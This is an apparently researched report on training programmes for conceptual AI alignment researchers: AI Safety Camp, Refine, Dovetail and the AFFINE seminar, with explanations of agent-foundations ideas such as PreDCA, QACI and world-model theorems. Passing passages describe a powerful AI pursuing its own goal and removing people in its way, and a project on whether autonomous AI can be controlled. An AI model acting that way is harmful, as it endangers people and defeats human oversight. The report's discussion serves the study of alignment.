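The length limit is meant to exclude lookup tables, which need a row for every possible history. If each observation is a single 0 or 1, that is over a billion rows after 30 steps. A policy that compresses the table must contain some structure to do so, and the hope is that this structure resembles an agent. But *n* must still be large enough to allow at least one real agent.

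The environments must also vary. If they were all mazes without loops, a policy that always followed the left-hand wall would solve every one, but nobody would call that policy an agent.

Finally, let struct(π) be a number between 0 and 1 that measures how agent-like a policy is on the inside, with 1 for an ideal agent and perhaps 0 for a lookup table. Let δ be the gap between a policy's performance and the ideal. The team wanted a function ε such that every policy passing the filter satisfies

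struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(*t*, δ, *n*),

with ε falling towards 0 as the policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. Without that last condition the statement is empty, since setting ε = 1 always makes it true. With a theorem of this kind, someone who knew the size of a trained model, how long it had run and how well it had done could calculate the least amount of agent structure it must contain.

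Altair's team read related work and asked what "structure", "modular" and "a model of something else" could mean mathematically. It wrote that the camp was too short to find a theorem version of the problem and prove it. The team did not reach a conjecture, which has to be definitely true or false, because it had specified only what kind of object struct and perf were, without defining them. By the end, the most promising idea was to borrow from algorithmic information theory, which measures the length of the shortest program that produces something. The team hoped this would give a way to say how many bits separate one algorithm from another.

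The team settled what form a theorem would need to take. It must rule out lookup tables, either by limiting the length of the policy or by testing it in environments the table doesn't cover. It must also specify how varied the environments are and how hard the task is. Several weaker theorems would be worth having, such as one showing that any policy that does better than average has some agent structure. The team would have been just as excited by a disproof, which would be a class of short policies that perform perfectly but contain nothing like an agent.

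The central difficulty remains in struct. Someone could define it so that the theorem came out true and said little about real AI systems.

### The funding crisis

While Altair's team was working, the camp was running out of money. Some of its earlier grants had come from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The organisers' December 2023 *Funding Case* says that after FTX collapsed they set aside $255,000 in case its creditors demanded the money back. In June 2023 they froze a year's salary for three staff, and their operations coordinator had to leave. Linsefors and Remmelt Ellen decided to run the 2024 edition as volunteers. They had $99,000 left, which they could spend only on participants' stipends.

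The 2024 camp still attracted 130 people to 26 projects. In their January appeal, Remmelt and Linsefors said they would not run another without funding. Donors had offered about $7,000 on a crowdfunding site, and another $21,000 would have paid for a minimal camp, in which the organisers helped project leads get started and then left them to work on their own.

Thomas Kwa, who had published work on Goodhart's law, argued against the camp. He thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had a good reason to refuse to fund it. MATS had become more prestigious, so the camp probably no longer attracted the strongest people. Only two of the papers the camp listed as its own dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. He also doubted that Ellen could tell good research from bad, because Ellen kept promoting another writer's arguments that Kwa considered worthless.

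The camp had hired a firm called Arb Research to assess it. In an early result, Arb found that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Kwa objected both to this measure and to the camp commissioning the assessment. He argued that a few researchers do most of the valuable work, so the number of researchers matters less than what they produce.

Oliver Habryka, who had evaluated the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund, looked at the proposed leads and teams for what he thought was the 2023 edition and was unexcited by almost all of them. He considered funding only the ones he liked, but there were too few. He still thought well of the fund's grants to earlier camps, but he objected that the leads had become much worse while the camp had come to depend on them more.

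Laplace, who had given €5,000 to keep the camp running, disagreed with Kwa. The project Laplace began at the 2022 camp was still going at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and about four of the six people on Laplace's team there had attended a camp. The list had only eight papers since 2018, so two recent ones didn't show much of a decline. Linsefors replied that most of the benefit came from what participants learned and did afterwards, and that the camp was meant for people MATS would miss. Some of its participants had later got into MATS. Another former participant thought MATS had more impact but guessed that the camp was about fifty times cheaper.

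A reader on LessWrong, the forum where much of the debate took place, at first found Kwa's criticism helpful. The reader later wrote in the comments on *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that Kwa's comparison with MATS was not very useful, because a healthy field needs several introductory programmes.

Habryka's objection is harder to answer, because it concerns the change to research leads. Laplace's good experience came from 2022, when established mentors proposed the projects. Laplace looked briefly at the 2024 projects and thought them no worse on average. That is some evidence against the objection, but Laplace's judgement and Habryka's were each one person's impression of a list of proposals. The 2023 edition that Habryka apparently turned down included Gillen's team, and he didn't say whether it was among the few he liked.

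The camp survived, and by the end of April 2024 the organisers had announced a tenth edition. That December they were raising money again. Remmelt, Linsefors and Kralisch (2024) said in *Funding Case* that $15,000 would let them support ten projects without a full programme, $40,000 would pay for an eleventh edition with 25 projects, and $300,000 would cover stipends for 40. *Funding Case* lists the stipend as $1,000 for a team member and $1,500 for a lead, only for those who said it would help their work. Linsefors planned to take a break from organising, and Kralisch took charge of the conceptual and technical projects.

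### Theory projects in 2025 and 2026

Abram Demski, an established theorist, led one of the 2025 projects. Its subject was trust between agents, as in his later MATS stream. Demski gave a talk on his research most weeks and usually met each of the four other members individually. They helped him revise a paper setting out his approach, and two of them became co-authors. He planned to put recordings of the talks online for others who wanted to learn the subject. According to *AI Safety Camp 10 Outputs*, he and two of the members were still meeting regularly. Unlike Gillen's and Altair's teams, which had to work out what their question was, Demski's could start from an agenda he had developed over years.

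Johannes Mayer's team of three had less to build on. Mayer wants to design the algorithms of intelligence directly instead of letting training produce them, so that people can understand them. His team worked on how a program could learn patterns efficiently in simple computable worlds, and reported conceptual and theoretical progress.

Ellen's own project that year began with an ambitious proposal, which invited people to help prove mathematically that fully autonomous AI could not be kept under control. The team later described its work as a first, exploratory step. It was trying to find out which quantities matter for controlling an agent, and whether the resources needed for control grow in proportion to those quantities, exponentially, or in sudden jumps.

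The 2026 edition included several conceptual alignment research projects that were further from agent foundations. Groundless, which works on conceptual questions about AI, recruited for three of the camp's tracks. One of these, AI 2037, was to examine the claim that AI systems will keep struggling to act as coherent wholes even as they become more intelligent. Another, Autostructures, was to design new kinds of interfaces for working with AI.

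Matt Farr's 2026 project started from a position paper he had already presented at several meetings. Farr worries that a capable AI system could propose new AI designs that existing tools can't interpret. Under the plan in *AI Safety Camp 11*, members with an engineering background would try to formalise the paper's arguments and work out how to test them, while those interested in policy could study what the arguments imply for regulation.

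## What did Refine try to do, and why did it run only once?

Adam Shimi started Refine because he thought that programmes like MATS mostly produced researchers for existing agendas. He wanted more people like John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy, who had each developed their own. In 2022, five people spent three months at Conjecture trying to do the same, with money from the Long-Term Future Fund. By Shimi's measure, none of them succeeded, and he did not run the programme again.

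### The argument for generalist mentors

Shimi explained his reasoning in an essay that Conjecture published in July 2022, just before the programme began. He thought no existing approach to alignment looked like a complete solution, but he expected many of them to be "productive mistakes", which fail but leave something that others can build on. He also drew on the history of science to argue for variety, citing work on electrolysis and chemical atomism. In confusing subjects, he argued, many people each find part of the answer by looking at the problem differently, and someone may put the parts together at the end. He thought a lone genius rarely finds the answer, so alignment needed more people working from more angles.

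However, almost every route into conceptual alignment research went through an established researcher, who taught newcomers a way of seeing the problem along with techniques for working on it. Shimi calls the assumptions trainees absorb this way "ontological commitments". For example, a trainee of Kosoy's might come to see alignment as a problem about agents with utility functions, while a trainee of Wentworth's might see it as a problem about which concepts different minds share. Both would then find it harder to think of an approach that starts from different assumptions.

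Shimi called this kind of training the "accelerated PhD model". At MATS, as in a doctorate, a beginner joins an advisor's line of research and learns by contributing to it, but in months instead of years. He agreed that this had many benefits but complained that it steered people away from trying anything completely new. He had helped with the 2022 AI Safety Camp, when established mentors proposed the projects, and he thought it had the same fault. Even AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course, seemed to him strongly influenced by Richard Ngo's view of the subject. PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings in researchers from other fields, came closer to what he wanted, but it didn't aim directly at new approaches to alignment. He hoped to recruit some of its fellows later.

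Refine would instead use generalist mentors, who understand the alignment problem well enough to criticise almost any approach but don't steer trainees towards the mentors' own agendas. This would also save specialists' time. Shimi was the only generalist mentor at first.

Shimi thought that mistaken ideas about qualifications kept good people out, too. In his view, beginners didn't need to know all the earlier literature, master mathematics and philosophy, or have a background in machine learning. Much good conceptual work, he wrote, uses only basic mathematics and philosophy. Abram Demski, who looks for skill in both mathematics and philosophy in his MATS trainees, would probably turn away some of the people Shimi had in mind.

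The last step in Shimi's argument is doubtful. Mentors may well pass on their assumptions, but people without a specialist mentor won't necessarily arrive at new ones, because they also absorb assumptions from what they read. Before Refine began, its participants were to read five essays on alignment, by Wentworth, Andrew Critch, Evan Hubinger, Paul Christiano and Nate Soares. These writers disagree with one another, which helps, but they were all already prominent in the field. A generalist mentor has opinions too. In the retrospective Conjecture published in November, Shimi wrote that all he had really provided was his own idiosyncratic ideas.

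### Five people in France and London

Refine was a full-time programme. Shimi advertised it in April 2022, offering a stipend of about $3,000 a month after tax, plus travel and housing. Participants did not have to work on Conjecture's research or on Shimi's own ideas. The aim was for each to leave with a "research bet", an idea promising enough to justify paying someone to pursue it for another six months.

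Shimi most wanted people who were "relentlessly resourceful", the investor Paul Graham's phrase for good start-up founders. By this Shimi meant people who keep finding new ways to attack a problem until they solve it. His second criterion was that applicants have access to unusual ideas. Understanding of alignment came third, partly because he assumed that anyone who applied would have some. He thought previous experience in the field could be a disadvantage if it limited which ideas seemed sensible to an applicant.

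He chose Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Chin Ze Shen, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Paul Bricman. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two had close contact with alignment research, two had thought about it a lot on their own, and one was fairly new to it. Linsefors had started AI Safety Camp four years earlier. They were to work in person from August to October, first in France for administrative reasons and then at Conjecture's offices in London.

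Conjecture's published plan reserved the first two weeks for reading and debate. One week was for the history and philosophy of science, including how sciences make progress. The other was for the epistemology of alignment, or how anyone could tell whether an approach to the problem is any good.

For the remaining ten weeks, participants repeated a single cycle. A participant proposed an idea and discussed it with Shimi, who asked what it assumed, what was interesting about it and where it failed. The two then decided whether to keep it open. They would close it if it turned out to be irrelevant or a low priority, or if neither could see how to improve or extend it. The participant would write something about a closed idea and move on to another. If the idea stayed open, the next round addressed the questions the discussion had raised. At the end, participants would produce a final write-up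 and Shimi would help them apply for grants or jobs.

In practice the research seems to have started a week early. Shimi held regular "blog post days", when everyone was supposed to publish something. *Refine's First Blog Post Day*, from mid-August, describes a single week of reading and exercises on epistemology, and the next report, *Refine's Second Blog Post Day*, came after a first week of research. Fewer posts appeared the second time, though Shimi wrote that the people who hadn't published had still done interesting research or reading. By mid-September he was pressing participants to produce ideas and worrying less about how clearly they explained them. He planned to work on clarity in October. *Refine's Third Blog Post Day/Week* lists four posts. The fifth participant, who was trying out a role supporting other people's research, didn't write one.

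Shimi worried about how constant judgement would affect people whose work might show no results for years. He decided to evaluate participants only at selection and after the programme. During the programme, he would only try to help them. MATS addressed a similar worry that winter by keeping its coaches separate from the people who evaluated trainees. Refine was too small for that, so Shimi had to do both jobs himself.

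He asked specialists to help with the final evaluation. Steve Byrnes, Ramana Kumar, Hubinger, Kosoy and Wentworth agreed to look at the work of at least a few participants and say whether it excited them.

### What the participants wrote

The participants published around 25 posts. LessWrong's *Refine* page lists 19 of them. Of those, Bricman wrote eight, Chin seven, Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linsefors one. Leake's posts are not on the page.

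Chin had been an engineer in the oil and gas industry, where making a process safe means listing the ways it could fail, estimating how likely each one is and guarding against it. In August Chin wrote that this way of thinking had made alignment harder to understand. Chin had read the standard books and taken an introductory course, but still pictured a very powerful AI as a tool, and couldn't see why, of all the things it might do, it would kill everyone. Conversations at Refine suggested a different picture, in which the AI pursues a goal of its own and removes people because they are in the way. Chin was still very unsure of having understood the problem.

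This was real progress for a newcomer, but towards the view that most alignment researchers already held. Shimi had wanted people with unusual backgrounds because they might find unusual approaches. Chin did return to the engineering perspective a week later, in a post listed by LessWrong on whether AI safety could be treated as a technical problem in engineering safety. Chin's last post listed there, from early November, is a newcomer's guide to the field.

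Bricman proposed several schemes for supervising AI systems. In one, called an oversight league, an agent tries to satisfy an evaluator program. The evaluator begins with a fixed set of good examples chosen by people. As the agent improves, it produces subtler imitations of good behaviour, and the evaluator learns to reject them. Bricman hoped this contest would push the evaluator towards an accurate model of what people want. He compared it to generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones.

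Shimi objected that many different evaluators could fit the same starting examples, and nothing in the scheme selected the right one. If the good examples all showed people who were happy and looked happy, an evaluator could learn to reward either. Another reader thought the scheme would train an agent to be very good at whatever was easy to measure, and asked how the evaluator would ever learn about people. Bricman conceded that the evaluator had no contact with people after the start, and considered letting it ask them for more examples. He was unsure whether the contest alone would be enough, because adversarial networks produce images that are closer to real ones than random noise is, but still flawed. The exchange is a good example of how a generalist mentor like Shimi can find a gap in a proposal without needing a research agenda of his own.

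Leake's contribution to the second blog post day was about someone else's idea. It explained PreDCA, a proposal by Kosoy for an AI that works out who its user is and then pursues that user's goals. To do so, the AI needs a way to tell from a program's behaviour whether it is an agent and what it wants. Suppose a program *G* follows the policy *G*\*, and *U* is a utility function that *G* might be pursuing. The proposal imagines replacing *G*\* with a random policy π and asks how often the replacement would do at least as well:

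g(*G* | *U*) = −log₂ Pr[*U*(π) ≥ *U*(*G*\*)].

If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as *G* at achieving *U*, then g is 10. The proposed score is g minus *K*(*U*), the length in bits of the shortest description of *U*. If that length is 6, the program's score is 4, and a higher score means the program is more like an agent. Without the subtraction, anything would count as an excellent agent for some goal. For example, a table perfectly achieves the goal of being exactly that table, but that goal takes a very long description because it specifies every detail of the table.

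To find its user, the AI looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. It rules out some candidates and adopts the goals the rest had before it existed, so it gains nothing by later changing what its user wants.

One reader of Leake's post thought that the formula might still pick an empty goal. Suppose a person makes *N* yes-or-no choices, the random policies make each choice by tossing a coin, and *U* is "do exactly what this person's brain would do". Only one of the 2ᴺ possible sequences of choices satisfies that goal, so g is *N*. If a description of the brain takes *B* bits, the score is about *N* − *B*. This score rises by one point with every choice, while an ordinary goal's score rises more slowly because many sequences would achieve it equally well. After enough choices, the formula would pick the empty goal. The objection depends on which random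 policies the comparison uses, which the reader also asked about.

Kosoy gave Leake feedback on a draft of the post. So at least one participant learned a specialist's agenda and got help from that specialist, even though the programme had no specialist mentors. Leake then wrote a different proposal, QACI, inspired by PreDCA. In QACI, the AI first sends its user a file of random text, and the user spends a day with it and sends back an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the user would have answered if the file had contained a real question, such as how to write down human values as a utility function. The user could improve that answer over further imaginary days until satisfied with it. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson later supplied most of the mathematics.

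### None out of five

Shimi's retrospective, which Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, gives the result as zero out of five. Two participants were pursuing their own research ideas, but these weren't radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an agenda. Another had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, which means helping other people enter the field and do research. The last felt they had more to learn before working on alignment directly. Shimi didn't say which participant was which.

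He was much happier with the other results. The participants had become more productive and met many researchers. In an exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. The survey is weak evidence, since it covers only five people, the organiser had just spent three months helping them, and they had to guess what else they would have done.

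The evaluators' individual judgements seem never to have been published. Shimi wrote only that several alignment researchers thought the participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. In a footnote he added that some participants had been working on alignment before they came, and that some of the feedback had been negative. He gave the praise more weight because he considered the field generally negative. He didn't say how many of the five evaluators had replied, or what any of them thought of a particular post, so readers can't check his verdict against theirs.

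In a review of its first eight months, published the day before, Conjecture (2022) similarly judged that Refine had worked better as field-building than as research. Most participants said the main benefit was being immersed in the field and understanding the hard parts of alignment better.

Five people are too few to show whether generalist mentors work. If each participant in a programme like Refine had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, that would be extraordinary in a field with only a handful of such agendas. Even then, all five would fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Shimi also counted the results within weeks of the programme's end, which is early for such slow work.

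### What Shimi would have done differently

Shimi blamed himself for not pursuing the goal hard enough, starting with where he advertised. He had used websites and chat groups popular with effective altruists and the rationalist community around LessWrong, so the applicants were alike in many ways. He wrote that he had no chance of ending up with a linguist or a sociologist unless he went out to look for one. He said every training programme he knew of had this problem. PIBBSS had assembled a more varied group but still struggled to attract social scientists.

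He also thought he should have selected more strictly. Someone who starts independent conceptual research straight after a three-month programme has to want to do it immediately, cope with the emotional and financial strain, come up with ideas, and make mistakes and learn from them. Most participants did well on these points overall, but each needed to improve on at least one.

The teaching had consisted mostly of discussing a few of Shimi's ideas about alignment and giving feedback. He now wanted more explicit exercises, a broad tour of existing research, and an early period in which participants looked for as many flaws as possible in current views of the problem. Participants had started without this understanding of the problem, so he had spent much of his time as a mentor translating their ideas into a form relevant to alignment.

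These changes partly conflicted with the argument Shimi had made in July, because a tour of existing research would probably give trainees some of the assumptions he had wanted to spare them. He presumably thought that a critical survey of many approaches would do less harm than a long apprenticeship in one, and he may be right. But he had found that people need to know a lot about a problem before their new ideas about it are useful, which is also one of the main reasons for having a specialist mentor.

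Refine's participants came from communities that already talked about alignment in similar ways, so the program was a poor test of whether specialist mentors narrow what trainees work on.

### Why there was no second cohort

In July Shimi had written that if Refine succeeded, repeating and expanding it would become one of Conjecture's priorities. By November he doubted its goal. He argued that training people to find new agendas leaves the hardest question, what has to be done to solve alignment, to whoever comes next. He didn't want to leave it to them because he expected advanced AI fairly soon and had his own ideas about the question, which his epistemology team at Conjecture was working on. He also thought that almost everyone else he knew in field-building was better at it than he was, while hardly anyone else was doing his kind of research.

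Conjecture was less confident about that research. In its review, it credited the team with taking on questions that few others were studying, but concluded that the work had so far mostly identified the hard part of the problem without making progress on it. The company still believed that the field needed a wide range of approaches, but because its money was limited, it had decided to focus its own research on a single agenda. That left less room for a programme meant to increase the number of approaches. Conjecture was also the fiscal sponsor of a MATS cohort in London.

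MATS was another of Shimi's reasons for stopping. He praised it for expanding conceptual alignment research, though four months earlier he had described it as a source of researchers for existing agendas. He also thought its organisers were open to some of Refine's ideas. A commenter on the retrospective doubted that MATS could replace Refine. The commenter wrote that MATS gave every trainee a mentor, put little emphasis on radically new agendas, and seemed to favour applicants with existing work or connections in AI safety. Shimi replied that he had given the organisers a short reading list on the history of science and explained why he thought mistakes were important to progress. He believed they were also trying to show trainees more of the field than their own mentor's part.

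He didn't expect MATS to provide access to people from very different backgrounds, though he thought PIBBSS might. He also said that when he thought of Refine, he was frustrated partly because people outside the United States had no programme they could attend in person, and no programme anywhere spent much time on conceptual alignment research. He thought both gaps were closing.

Another commenter, who had taken part in the MATS trial of 2021–22, remembered it as more open-ended than the later cohorts and had found that helpful at the time. Someone else asked how many conceptual researchers other programmes had produced, but Shimi knew of no figures to compare with his zero out of five.

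Refine never came back, and by November 2025 the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* entry described it in the past tense.

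## What have newer theory-only programmes changed?

Two newer programmes concentrate on theory, and their organisers don't expect beginners to solve much in the first few months. The Dovetail fellowship pays people to work on the mathematics of agents and has kept some of them on after the initial period. AFFINE, which first ran in spring 2026, is a month-long seminar on the hardest conceptual problems in alignment and doesn't ask participants to produce new research.

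### Dovetail's first cohort

Alex Altair, whom Dovetail's *Contributors* describes as a former MIRI fellow, MATS trainee and AI Safety Camp research lead, started the Dovetail fellowship in autumn 2024. His camp team had spent most of its three months learning the background. He kept much the same format for the fellowship, but he paid participants and could extend their time if things went well.

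Altair writes in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* that fourteen people applied, of whom he interviewed four and accepted three. A member of his camp team, apparently Alfred Harwood, a physics PhD, joined them automatically. Altair turned some applicants down because their mathematics was too weak, and others because theirs was so strong that he couldn't have helped them. Some had interests too far from his own, or seemed to be applying to anything connected with AI.

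The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000. Fellows earned $25 an hour and chose how many hours to work. By mid-February 2025 he had spent about $24,000 on their wages, for roughly 1,000 hours of research. Fellows averaged about 250 hours each, nearly twice what AI Safety Camp expects but far fewer than a full-time MATS programme involves.

The four fellows wrote four explainers of existing research, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts about ideas they had not yet formalised. Altair encourages beginners to write explainers because they have to read unfamiliar papers anyway, and trying to explain a paper shows them where their understanding stops. Writing explainers also prepares them to write up their own results. He thinks most research is badly explained, so other people benefit too. He admits that a good explainer takes a long time and that the fellows could have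 spent that time looking for new results.

An explainer can also lead to a result. A regulator is anything that keeps a system's output steady, as a thermostat does. In their 1970 paper on the good regulator theorem, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Dovetail's *Our Writings* lists an explainer of the theorem, which notes that people dispute whether the paper shows this. *Our Writings* also lists a proof of a version for a regulator that has imperfect knowledge of its environment and tries to make the output as predictable as possible.

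The first three months produced no papers. Altair points out that someone doing experiments can train a small model, test a hypothesis and write a paper in that time, even if the hypothesis is wrong. He thinks useful progress in agent foundations usually takes longer. He also blames his own lack of skill, since he knows of researchers who have taken three months to produce the kind of results he wants. He wrote that after three years of research he had not produced a result himself.

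Altair had let each fellow choose the project that interested them most, and he couldn't keep up with four technical projects. The fellows helped one another by reading papers and textbooks together, but their weekly group meetings were too brief for everyone to follow everyone else's work. Altair thought some fellows would have been just as happy on a shared project. He concluded that it still takes about three months to prepare someone for this research, and he extended the fellowship by four months.

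### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

Harwood became Altair's co-leader, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, gave the group a grant. For the next round, Dovetail (2025) advertised a ten-week fellowship for four to six people, from enthusiastic undergraduates to postdoctoral researchers, paid at a rate of £36,000 a year. Fellows could work remotely, but the leaders especially wanted people in the UK. They planned two to five meetings a week and asked each fellow for a write-up at the end.

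The leaders now estimated that people need about six weeks to learn enough agent foundations to see how its concepts relate to the research problems. That would leave a newcomer four of the ten weeks, so the offer to extend some fellowships to a year was very important. The leaders treated the first ten weeks partly as a trial for working together longer. Applicants also did some of the preparation beforehand. After two interviews, they were paid £200 to write a project proposal, which took six to ten hours.

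The 2026 round paid £30 an hour, up from about £17, but offered less security (Dovetail, 2026). ARIA required fellows to live in the UK, start by 1 June and finish by mid-August, and any extension depended on finding more money. MATS may have no agency theorist mentoring in a given season, whereas Dovetail has had leaders in the field every time, though beginners outside the UK could not apply in 2026.

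### A theorem about world models

Santiago Cifuentes became a Dovetail fellow in November 2025 and by early February had completed a paper extending a theorem that Richens and three co-authors at Google DeepMind had published the year before. Dovetail's leaders had suggested adapting this theorem as a project in their 2025 advertisement.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent always sees which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. When it takes action *a* in state *s*, it moves to state *s*′ with probability P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), or P for short. P describes how the environment works, and a "world model" is a reasonably accurate estimate of P.

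The agent receives goals made of sub-goals that it must achieve in order, such as reaching one state and then another. A goal can also offer a choice between several such sequences. The number of sub-goals in the longest sequence is the goal's depth. Suppose that for every goal of depth up to *n*, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then someone who only watches which actions the agent chooses for different goals can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

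|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For example, suppose an agent is half as likely to succeed as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on goals of depth up to 101. If P is 0.5, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. At depth 10,001, it is off by at most 0.01. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper about training language models to simulate the environments AI agents work in, cites the theorem as a reason general agents need world models.

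The proof gives the agent either-or goals. For example, suppose a robot always makes the best choice, and a stiff door opens with probability *p* each time the robot pushes it, then swings shut. The robot can start by turning left or right. If it turns left, it succeeds when the door opens at most *k* times in the first 100 pushes, and if it turns right, it succeeds when the door opens more than *k* times. An examiner can estimate *p* from the robot's choices by repeating the test with *k* = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and noting when the robot switches from right to left. If it first turns left at *k* = 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

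This is a weaker sense of "contain" than the title may suggest. The theorem concerns what an observer can work out from the agent's behaviour, whatever is inside the agent. A lookup table could satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't solve the agent-structure problem. It also doesn't cover agents that aim only at the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can't recover anything about the probabilities from such an agent's choices.

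### What Cifuentes added

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes that assumption for agents with δ below ½. The limit is necessary for this kind of test because a robot that tosses a fair coin to decide its first turn always has at least half the best possible chance of success, and an observer learns nothing about the door from its choice. Below the limit, the error still shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, but the bound is looser than for an agent that doesn't randomise.

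He then proved the same bound for agents that see only part of their environment. It holds even for an agent that can't tell any two states apart. A blind robot that wanders at random will eventually push the door 100 times, and it could achieve the goal without ever finding out. Its only important decision is which way to turn at the start, and to get that right it needs to know how often the door opens.

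Cifuentes acknowledges that this result depends heavily on the set-up. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the hidden states. The theorem might also fail if the agent had to finish quickly, because wandering at random would be too slow. Goyal and Yadav take another approach to the same problem in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*. They assume that the environment can be reset repeatedly, and show that the agent must then have a model that predicts its observations.

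His last result uses simpler goals, each a choice between two sequences. In the door example, the examiner offers the robot a choice between *r* openings in a row and *s* failures in a row. The openings have probability *p*ʳ and the failures (1 − *p*)ˢ. By varying *r* and *s*, the examiner can find where the two are about equal and solve for *p*. For agents that don't choose at random, the error shrinks in proportion to (log *n*)/*n*. With *n* = 10,000, that is about a tenth of 1/√*n*, ignoring constant factors.

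These goals only partly meet the advertisement's request for a more plausible set. If *p* = 0.5, the chance of 100 openings in a row is less than one in 10³⁰. The theorem requires the agent to choose well even between outcomes this unlikely, but real training would almost never reward it for doing so.

Still, one fellow, Cifuentes, wrote a technical paper in about three months, which nobody in Altair's first cohort had managed. He started with a precise theorem and a proof to adapt, and he says his proof strategy for agents that choose at random is identical to the original. Altair's camp team had to work out what its theorem should say. A project like Cifuentes's is a much safer choice for a ten-week fellowship, although it gives the fellow less practice in finding the right definitions. The other closing talks listed in *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* ranged from an introduction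 to computational mechanics, which studies how processes store and generate information, to a talk by Winter Cross on why certain robust policies must have internal structure. Fellows still seem to have worked mostly on separate projects.

### The AFFINE seminar

From 28 April to 28 May 2026, thirty people met in a chateau at Hostačov in the Czech Republic to study the alignment of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The core organisers were Mateusz Bagiński, who had moved from cognitive science into agent foundations; Noa "Ouro" Hölzer; and Julia Persson, who had worked on QACI with Tamsin Leake. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) listed a budget of $179,520, or about $6,000 per participant. A private funder paid for the seminar. Participants needed strong technical skills but no knowledge of AI safety. So many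 people applied that AFFINE added an online version.

Like Wentworth, the organisers think the field has no paradigm. They think a programme that needs results within months pushes people to accept an existing framing of the problem too early. They also note that AI systems are getting very good at well-specified mathematics, and they expect progress to depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions. By that argument, AI systems could soon do much of the work in a project like Cifuentes's.

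Participants mostly taught one another. A participant would choose a topic, read about it and talk to people until they could teach it, then mark themselves in an app as willing to explain it. Anyone interested could book a session. There were planned talks and workshops four days a week, and participants could run their own sessions on two other days.

Having participants teach each other makes better use of scarce mentors, because one participant can teach many others what a mentor has explained. It also exposes participants to more than one research agenda. Refine had tried to protect newcomers from a single agenda by doing without specialist mentors, but AFFINE's organisers brought in 19 mentors with different views, including Abram Demski, Richard Ngo, Vanessa Kosoy and Linda Linsefors. Some mentors stayed for only part of the month. However, a participant who has misunderstood a topic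 may teach the misunderstanding to everyone else.

The organisers had trouble persuading participants that they didn't have to produce anything. According to the retrospective that AFFINE published a month later, participants kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted and deliver it. One participant recalled a compulsory session halfway through at which the organisers told everyone to stop, because they were putting far too much effort into visible output. The organisers eventually told participants directly to look in the right kind of direction and not expect much progress in a month. They believe this worked, and mention how often people filled the whiteboards, which shows that people were talking but is weak evidence that they understood the problem better.

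On a scale of one to ten, participants gave average ratings of 9.1 for how strongly they would recommend the seminar, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity and 8.1 for its long-term effect on their mental state. On average, they were still in touch with 7.3 people they had met there. The retrospective doesn't say how many people answered. A month is also too short to judge a long-term effect, and people often rate an intense month with good company highly regardless of how much they learned.

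Some participants wanted to work on policy or public communication instead of research. The organisers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but these participants said the seminar had been much more useful than governance events. The organisers now want to recruit such people deliberately.

They were more critical of their own teaching. They wanted a clearer purpose from the start, better-organised material and a regular mentor for each participant. Much like Shimi after Refine, they also wanted the curriculum to begin with the hard problems. They thought they had scheduled too much and left too little time for thinking at a whiteboard.

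Johannes Mayer, who had led a project at AI Safety Camp, had raised a more basic objection before the seminar began. He thought the organisers had no account of how people become good at alignment research. In his experience, beginners often escape a confusing problem by studying something difficult but clear, such as linear algebra. He wanted the seminar to teach people to notice their confusion and keep working when there was no obvious next step. John Wentworth, in his MATS stream, was the only person he knew of who had seriously tried to teach these skills on a larger scale, and he thought even Wentworth had covered only a fraction of them. Bagiński replied that the organisers intended to teach such skills but didn't expect most people to acquire them. He thought participants should first learn which approaches had already failed and why.

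Mayer became one of the mentors. After the seminar, AFFINE's organisers listed Wentworth's MATS programme and MIRI's workshops among the things they wanted to study.

The organisers had hoped to give about ten participants another eleven months to develop as researchers. They estimated that a minimal version would cost at least $60,000 more, and that the seminar and a full fellowship together would cost about $1.6 million. A month after the seminar, the fellowship was still only a plan. They had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and were asking donors to pay the three core organisers the minimum wage for two months while they prepared.

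## How much of a doctorate do these programmes supply?

Adam Shimi called the MATS model an "accelerated PhD". A trainee in a theory stream meets a mentor about as often as a doctoral student meets an advisor, and has plenty of peers, but has far less time and receives no degree. AI Safety Camp and Refine offered less than MATS in most respects.

| | Doctorate | MATS theory stream | AI Safety Camp | Refine |
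|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background study | Courses and years of reading | Mostly done before arrival | Done during the project | Two weeks planned at the start |
| Paid time | About five years, usually funded | 10–12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | Three months part-time, with a small stipend for some | Three months |
| Supervision | Around an hour a week with an advisor | At least an hour a week with an established researcher | A weekly meeting with a lead who may be a beginner | Regular discussion with one generalist mentor |
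| Peers | Other students, rarely in agent foundations | A large cohort with few theorists | A small team on one project | Four other people |
| Examination | A thesis read by specialists | A reviewed plan and presentation, and the mentor's opinion | No thesis, but teams publish results | Specialists' opinions at the end |
| Credential | A degree | No degree, but perhaps a mentor's reference | No degree | No degree |
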